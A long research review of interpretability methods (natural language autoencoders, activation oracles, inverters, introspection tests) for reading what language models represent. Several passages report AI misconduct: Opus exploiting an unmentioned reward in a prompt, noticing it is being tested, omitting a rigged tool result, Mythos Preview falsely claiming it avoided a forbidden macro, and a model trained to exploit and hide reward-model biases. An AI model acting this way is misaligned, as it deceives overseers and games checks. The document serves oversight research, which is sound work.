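In practice, much of the information about the input is lost. Denamganaï had a language model pick out the true account of a conversation from alternatives that each had one or two false details. On a scale where 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means perfect accuracy, the model scored 92–100% with the transcript. With explanations from natural language autoencoders instead, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B.

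The inequality is about how much information is available, not how easily a particular model can use it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Across 32 ways of asking each question, it nearly always did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. The model apparently represents clues that it doesn't use when answering directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with just the document, so an auditor who wants to know the writer's native language would do better to ask Opus. The explanations are more useful for finding out what Qwen has inferred.

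Questions about causes are a better test of what activations can add to the transcript. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then repeated them without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer, which can't be determined from the transcript alone. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and a model reading them could recover little about its influence. Text from the logit lens or an activation oracle didn't help much either, though the oracle received only the generic prompt "Describe this text."

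Scores on Bazzani and Mossing's similar test levelled off early in training, and changing the training method didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and that the explanations may already convey what there is. They cite a later study by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. However, Denamganaï's probe results suggest that the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B contain some of this information that is missing from the text.

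### Ruling out inversion

A text-only baseline gets the exact input, while a reader gets only the activations, which may not preserve all of the input. An inversion baseline is a closer comparison because it reconstructs the input from the same activations and then answers from the reconstructed text.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) develops a strong version of this. Its inverter rebuilds a text of up to 64 tokens from the text's last activation, and a separate model uses the rebuilt text to answer questions about the original's main point and details. For Llama-3.1-8B, the inverter scored 0.46 out of 1 after basic training, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA reader. Rewarding the inverter for text that led to good answers raised its score to 0.61. Part of that increase may come from learning to produce text that the judge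 scores highly, since the same model supplied the rewards and the final scores, and 28% of the rebuilt texts were highly repetitive. But the inverter beat the oracle even with basic training, so an oracle's ability to answer questions about its target's input doesn't show that it can do more than invert.

In one test, Bauer and colleagues give the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different passages, and check whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. An oracle that only recovers the nearby words should fail, but one that recovers the earlier passage could pass, even though that passage is also part of the input.

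Changing the model instead of the text avoids this problem. If two fine-tuned models process exactly the same text, inversion cannot explain why the reader gives the right answer for each. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes such a condition, in which models with different hidden concepts receive prompts from the same set and the experimenters force the same neutral reply.

### Giving the reader different knowledge

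The remaining possibility is that the answer comes from the reader's own weights. When a reader starts as a copy of the target model, as in Anthropic's auditing game, it may have learned the target's secret through the same training. A correct answer is more informative when only the target has learned the fact. Testing the reader on facts that only it has learned measures how often it reports its own information as the target's.

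Fine-tuning only the target is the simplest way to create this difference. Li and colleagues also suggest using models whose training data ends at different dates, or questions that the two models answer differently given the same text. If the reader switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, those activations probably caused the change.

A reader from another model family might solve this problem, but it may also read the activations less accurately. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged about 8% on the benchmark of familiar facts, compared with 64% for a Llama reader. The answers might have been in the activations in a form that Ministral couldn't interpret. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses a trained adapter to translate between models, got better results across families, but readers from the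 target's own family still usually did better. The gap was largest for precise facts, which are what a test like PersonaQA requires.

Sharing the target's training doesn't always help the reader, either. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, oracles built on a model that had learned to conceal a word rarely recovered it. These oracles might have encoded the word but failed to name it, perhaps because they had also learned to conceal it.

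A tool that describes a model's internal state also needs to be tested on models that don't have the secret. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with the Taboo models, most secret words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong model, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models that had a different secret word.

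## Can a state be rebuilt from text that is false?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a check that an activation oracle lacks, because its reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. A close reconstruction shows that the explanation identifies the activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can do this while giving a false account of what the activation does.

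### Identifying and describing

Suppose an explanation of a state has two parts: the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The vocabulary helps the reconstructor find the right activation. If the reconstructor needs only the vocabulary, deleting the part about bad news won't lower the score. Replacing that part with a false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing the state, because only a correct account of the state's role predicts what happens next.

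Šekrst and Geld also return to the Dallas experiment. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase gives a clue to how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, the two would score equally. They acknowledge that this is idealised, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases wouldn't produce identical vectors.

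The difference between identifying an activation and describing it depends on which activations the reconstructor has to tell apart. For example, "sorry" appears in both sincere and sarcastic apologies. If their activations differ, words about the model's purpose help to identify the activation, and the wrong words may make the reconstruction less accurate. Training on a large and varied set of activations could therefore reward a good deal of true description, but only if the reconstructor interprets words in their ordinary sense, which the training objective doesn't require.

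### Four states and four false sentences

Suppose a model has only four possible states, and the verbalizer has one sentence for each.

| What the model is processing | True sentence | Swapped sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe | "This is a recipe" | "This is a contract" |
| A contract | "This is a contract" | "This is a love letter" |
| A love letter | "This is a love letter" | "This is a weather report" |
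| A weather report | "This is a weather report" | "This is a recipe" |

When trained on the true sentences, the reconstructor learns which state goes with each sentence and rebuilds all four states perfectly, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1. If we swap the sentences and retrain the reconstructor, it learns to produce the recipe state from "This is a contract", and likewise for the other rows of the table. The FVE is still 1, even though every sentence is now false.

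The four sentences can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, all of which allow an FVE of 1. Nine of these assignments make all four sentences false, and only one makes them all true.

The same thing works for texts of any length. Let $\pi$ be a reversible rule that replaces each text $z$ with another. If the verbalizer writes $\pi(z)$ and the reconstructor undoes the replacement before reading, the error doesn't change:

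$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can distinguish a code whose explanations are always true, when read at face value, from one whose explanations are always false.

The swap works only if the reconstructor is retrained, because the original reconstructor would return the wrong state for every swapped sentence. If the four states were vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the original reconstructor's FVE would be −1.67. We could therefore detect the swap by using a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer.

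### Why ordinary meaning has a head start

Ordinary meaning is the easiest code for a real autoencoder to use, so training doesn't settle on a code at random. Both halves start as copies of a language model that can already read and write English, and the warm start trains them on summaries that mostly make sense. The penalty for drifting keeps the text fluent and makes the verbalizer less likely to write "contract" where it would originally have written "recipe". A verbalizer that began swapping sentences before the reconstructor had adapted would also get poor rewards.

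This makes a complete swap unlikely. But the pressures depend on how researchers set up the training, and the penalty preserves whatever the model learned in the warm start, true or false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by telling Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. In its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

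| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that Claude, acting as judge, considered the claim true of the text.

But the autoencoder that started on false summaries may not have used its false claims as a code. Even when told to say only false things, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal. A separate autoencoder whose warm start covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have related to the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn to use. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

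Training did remove text that carried no information. In another version, every warm-start summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and this sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, the share of explanations that mentioned the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The explanations had a length limit, so words that didn't help the reconstructor took space from words that could. This creates pressure to drop useless words, but not to drop false statements that help the reconstructor.

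### Looking for a hidden code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting explanations and measuring how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences and rewriting it to remove contradictions each caused a large drop, which the researchers expected because both changes remove information.

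When two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false. If rewriting the text to remove such claims makes the reconstruction worse, some of the false ones may have been improving it, although the rewriting could also have removed true ones.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is based on the angle between the original and rebuilt activations, and a random match scores 0.

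| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Hide words like "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

A code that relied on spelling, punctuation or a choice between synonyms would probably be lost when the text was translated into French. The small drop therefore suggests that the reconstructor uses the text's content rather than its English wording. This fits the earlier evidence that middle layers represent concepts that are close to English words but are not themselves English.

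But the French result partly depends on the reconstructor, which is itself a language model that can read French. It could learn to rebuild a state with no language-like structure, such as the line number of a sentence in a list, from either language. Recovering the content in both languages therefore doesn't show that the activation is organised like a sentence in either. The drop after shuffling the words is also inconclusive. The activation might preserve relations such as who chased whom, but the reconstructor might also do worse because scrambled text is unlike anything it read in training.

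Translation can't detect the four-sentence swap, because a reconstructor that has learned to connect "This is a contract" with the recipe state would probably connect the French version with it too. Rewording tests can find a code hidden in the wording, like the garbled text that some early runs without a warm start produced, but they miss a code made of ordinary sentences that are false.

Dingeto found codes of that kind in small models trained on made-up stories, where the truth of every claim was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation had her at a market with a mirror, about to paint, yet it scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the one true detail, lowered the score by 0.01, while changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. Mia's next activity appears in the story only after the point where the activation was taken, so "paint" must have encoded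 some other information.

Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training, even though the autoencoders had started from correct descriptions. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto scored the same explanations with a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. For the kinds of detail affected by a code, the original reconstruction depended on 53–89% of claims, while the new one depended on 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't due to the new reconstructor being worse in general.

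These models were tiny, and each detail had only 6 to 20 possible values, which makes it easy to give a word a new meaning. Denamganaï tried a similar check on two of Anthropic's released autoencoders. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor was at least as good as the original at using the explanations to pick out true accounts of a conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that its explanations are partly in a private code. Neither autoencoder was good at separating true accounts from similar false ones, so private codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

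### How often the explanations are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as an article on Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and judged each one against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives these figures for the share of claims that were plausible:

| Type of claim | Example | Plausible |
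|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the text. One explanation of the Korean article named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the article could easily have mentioned but didn't. Claims were more likely to be true if they appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and treating individual details with suspicion.

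They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak test of any single claim.

Šekrst and Geld take the second difference as evidence that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. If it measured truth, they argue, it would treat related and unrelated falsehoods alike. This seems too strong, because a related falsehood usually implies something true. An explanation that names the wrong Korean king still correctly implies that the text is about Korean royalty, so a reconstructor that responded only to the true part would show the same pattern. Their more serious objection is that every deleted claim was about the input text,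 so the experiment provides no evidence about claims that describe what the model is doing or why.

The rate of false claims in the Claude autoencoders stayed roughly flat throughout training. If true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones, it should have fallen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage false claims, though it doesn't seem to discourage them either.

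Results on open models look worse than Anthropic's. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that an index of errors rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Half of the index measures bad writing, so these correlations overstate how closely false claims follow the FVE. But the share of unsupported claims also rose, and the plausibility of the normally started autoencoder in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* fell by almost two-thirds. Differences in the models, the length of training or the judges could explain the disagreement with Anthropic's result.

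Lek and colleagues studied the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in their explanations. This standard is strict and probably counts many guesses about what comes next as unsupported. The explanations were still useful, because a language model given only the explanation could answer questions about the text's topic, sentiment or grammar with 79–86% accuracy.

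One of their examples shows how a false claim can still be informative. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two of the surnames look like garbled versions of "Grizzell". A reconstructor could easily use that resemblance, even though a person would see only wrong names.

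### Why the details go wrong

The simplest explanation is that the activation often doesn't contain the details, or at least not in a form that is easy to read. In Dingeto's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The warm start trains the verbalizer to write confident, specific summaries, so when the details are missing, it may invent ones that fit the subject, much as activation oracles do.

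The reconstructor does little to correct these guesses. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder's explanations and replaced them one at a time with different claims. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share must be higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, most of the reconstruction score seems to come from the gist of the explanation.

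Some false words also do little harm to the reconstruction. On a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with one that didn't appear in the text. Choosing the false word that gave the best reconstruction removed about 87% of the penalty for using a random one. Reinforcement learning also favours wording that reconstructs well, so it could produce such words without anyone intending to deceive.

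Denamganaï's results are close to what Šekrst and Geld would predict. For Qwen2.5-7B, the explanations closed 58–74% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy when the task was to pick the right conversation out of unrelated ones, but only 12% when the task was to tell a true account from slightly altered versions.

Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors treat the error rate for claims they can check as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing, which they usually can't check. This is a sensible precaution, but it is a guess, because nobody has measured whether a verbalizer describes the model's intentions more or less accurately than it describes the text.

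### Changing what training rewards

Two methods published in September 2026 are meant to reduce these errors. Lek and colleagues keep the autoencoder but change how it is scored. In ordinary training, the reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation, so useful information in the explanation can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation rules out east and west. North and south still average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before.

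Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the activation remains. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the information that the answer is north or south leaves only north. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise across many noise levels.

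| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text and had fewer writing faults, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA also can't rule out the four-sentence swap, because its reconstructor could learn the swapped code just as well.

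Zhao and colleagues bring in an outside reader. Their inverter, described earlier, rebuilds the input text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text. After ordinary training, the inverter writes eight versions for each activation, and each version gets a score:

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well the separate model can answer questions about the main point and about a detail, with another check against the original text. $A$ measures how well the names and numbers in the two texts match. Training then makes the inverter more likely to write high-scoring versions and less likely to write low-scoring ones. The low-scoring versions are essential, because training only on the high-scoring ones barely helped.

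This avoids the four-sentence swap because the model answering the questions isn't trained with the inverter. It interprets "This is a contract" as meaning that the text is a contract, so the score drops if the text is a recipe.

The most striking result comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. All the readers used activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

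| Reader | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| LatentQA reader | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% | 96% |
| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% | 70% |

The inverter invents far fewer names than the other readers, but it hardly ever gets one right. It mostly leaves the name out, which is much better for an auditor than a confident guess. The improvement probably comes from rebuilding the text before answering, which lets the second model detect that no name is given, whereas the other readers had learned always to answer. The new rewards don't explain it, since the inverter invented even fewer names before they were added.

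Preference training lowered accuracy on the patient's sex to 70%, the same as guessing without any information about the patient. But on a set of harmful requests, it raised the inverter's score for identifying what the user wanted from 0.64 to 0.77, while the other readers scored 0.54–0.66. The rewards seem to favour the main point of a text over details that the training questions rarely covered.

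Zhao and colleagues can reward accuracy because they have the original text to compare with. That works for a patient's name, but no such text exists for checking an explanation of what the model intends.

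## Does the model act on what the text says?

Researchers can still test an explanation that mentions a plan, because it implies something about what the model will do next. If Claude is planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme. The Dallas experiment tested the label "Texas" this way, but finding the right features took a lot of manual work. A natural language autoencoder makes such changes much easier, because researchers can edit the explanation and have the reconstructor turn the new text into a vector.

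### Changing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used in 2025 to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before it begins the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation for the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

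The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edit}} - \hat h_{\text{orig}}$$

They then added this difference to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

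Here $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. The reconstructor makes mistakes, but the two explanations share most of their words, so many of the mistakes should be the same in both reconstructions and cancel out in the subtraction.

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". An $\alpha$ of 0.5 is also a large change, since it turns the activation by about 27 degrees if the added vector is at right angles to it.

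Replacing the activation outright is a stricter test, because the size of the change then depends on the edited text and not on a number the researcher chooses:

$$h \rightarrow \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\hat h_{\text{edit}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{edit}} \rVert}$$

On Opus 4.6, this did not change the rhyme. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning.

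So Opus could still reach "rabbit" after its state at that layer and token was replaced with one rebuilt from text about a mouse. Opus may store the plan across several tokens, or later tokens may already have access to it from earlier layers at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The success on Haiku makes the choice of layer a plausible explanation for the failure on Opus, although the two models differ in many other ways.

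The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely, whatever Opus was planning. A push from "rabbit" towards "mouse" might also change the rhyme even if the original explanation was wrong about the plan. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reconstructor can turn text into a vector that steers the model than that the verbalizer correctly described Opus's plan.

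### Changing a reward

Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The explanations did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this was an alignment test, and described both odd and even answers as still possible.

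Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for the last character of the code, so that the explanation described even numbers as penalised. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, added the average at that one token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. Opus gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't introduce the word "odd" or any particular number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word in the answer.

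The random vector is a fairly weak control, though. Opus gives odd numbers by default, so an edit that only erased the information about the reward would have the same effect as one that turned the reward into a penalty. A random vector probably wouldn't erase that information, while a vector built by removing the word "reward" easily could. To tell whether the edit erased the reward or turned it into a penalty, researchers would need a case in which the penalty and the default led to different answers.

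The behaviour itself was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward, or small details of the prompt or of how the computer rounded its arithmetic, could greatly alter how often Opus gave even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Does Claude suspect a test?

Researchers can also do the reverse, changing the model's situation or its activations and checking whether the explanations change to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

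In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the verbalizer on each token. A language model then graded the explanations, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 explanations did. The language model's grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

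Nobody can observe whether Opus really believed it was in a test. The researchers therefore made three changes that should make such a belief more or less likely:

| Change | Evaluations | Awareness in the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | 16 | Above 5% on 10 of them |
| Steer towards or away from awareness | 6 | Rose or fell as expected on all 6 |
| Make the prompts more realistic | 11 | Equal or lower on all 11 |

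For the first comparison, the researchers used seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. In seven of the ten evaluations where awareness exceeded 5%, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai and 4% (2 out of 50) in real coding sessions at Anthropic.

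These percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of showing awareness, about 26% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens sampled, and about 95% with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the explanations showed less of it than the model's own writing did. One reason is that Opus wrote about its suspicion in only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of tokens would often miss it. But even the explanations for tokens right next to those statements didn't mention a test, so sampling can't be the whole reason.

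To make the steering vector, the researchers subtracted activations on a neutral prompt from activations on a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. They added this vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so extra mentions of testing might show only that the verbalizer can recognise a vector about testing. Steering away from awareness of testing is more informative. In the three alignment tests from an earlier audit where Opus showed appreciable awareness before steering, stronger steering steadily reduced suspicions of testing in both the verbalizer's explanations and Opus's own writing.

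To make the prompts more realistic, Claude rewrote them as requests a user might send. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Several of the drops in awareness were small enough to be noise.

Asking the model whether the transcript looks like a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two drawbacks. The question might prompt the model to combine clues it hadn't combined before, and a deceptive model might lie. A verbalizer works from only one activation, and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully, so it might be honest even when the target model is not. Šekrst and Geld reply that honesty wouldn't make the description correct, since people who give wrong reasons for their own choices are usually sincere.

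### Concepts that researchers put there

Asking the model works only if it can report on its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by adding a steering vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected the change. The vector was again the difference between activations on a prompt about the concept and those on a neutral prompt.

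Researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 in its prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations. In one trial, they injected the concept of text in capital letters, and the model answered that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it answered that it noticed nothing.

Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, because asking what it was thinking about would have left open a trivial explanation. Steering a model towards love makes it more likely to write "love", so the answer "I am thinking about love" may reflect only this bias. To answer that it has noticed an injected thought, a model first needs some internal sign that something is unusual. Opus 4.1 answered that it had noticed one before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the concept.

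At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The other Claude models that could do this succeeded less often. Lindsey cautions that other details in the answers, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

A second experiment comes closer to showing that a model uses its earlier states. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intentional. Its account of what it had meant to write therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text.

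*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), repeats the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The results varied a lot between layers:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54% | 1–14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32% | 1–13% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none. But Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama only 50, so their true false alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The percentages in the table also exclude incoherent replies, and the Llama figures exclude injection strengths at which detection stayed below 25% at every layer.

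Injection also made Qwen more likely to answer yes to other strange questions. At one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is genuine, because at certain layers the model reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any of the other questions.

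Qwen named a specific but wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it.

Two other findings support this. When the steering stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the right concept much less often. Correct names also appeared later in the replies than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that the models name the right concept mainly because continued steering makes them likely to write about it.

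*Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on open models posted on LessWrong, accepts that models sometimes notice injected concepts but offers a simpler explanation. An injection changes the entropy of the model's predictions (how uncertain it is about the next word), and the model might be reacting to that change. This fits the "apple" result well, because a change in uncertainty carries no information about the concept.

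The effect is also hard to reproduce. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model that Lederman and Mahowald used. Their results were very sensitive to the prompt, the layer and the injection strength, so a difference in any of these might explain why the replication failed.

The ability probably depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection and no false alarms across a range of prompts. The model did best when it answered as the assistant it had been trained to be. Lindsey likewise found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests.

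These results show that a model's own report is a poor substitute for a trained reader for finding out what the model's state contains. Even the best models missed most injections, and an open model that correctly reported an injection usually couldn't name what had been injected.

### What audits found

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to investigate its own models before release. In the most convincing case, the explanations led the researchers to something outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In five transcripts, one for each language, the explanations mentioned the language long before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

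The mention of vodka in one of the prompts doesn't seem to explain why the model answered in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Because Opus seemed to give so much weight to the user's "real" language on so little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They searched the data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

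In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and looked back at that answer when it replied.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, as in the Dallas experiment. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus was reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. This supports the claim that Opus used its own earlier answer.

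The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The timing makes this reading reasonable, but the graph doesn't test it.

A third case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model never wrote this itself. The code shows that the statement was false, but it is harder to establish whether the model had a grader in mind. The experiment with odd and even numbers was an attempt to study this sort of reasoning in a simpler setting.

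### An auditing game

In all these cases, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. To test whether an autoencoder helps find a hidden objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have one. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

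An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew these biases were documented, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, ran the verbalizer on the response and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even when they had a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained both tools on the same layer and on general text that didn't include the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

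This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The autoencoder also didn't help agents find noticeably more of the individual biases. When agents could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, which included the invented documents, they did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder was almost a distraction. The autoencoder helped when agents could search all the training data, because they then spent most of their time on the later stages, which didn't include those documents.

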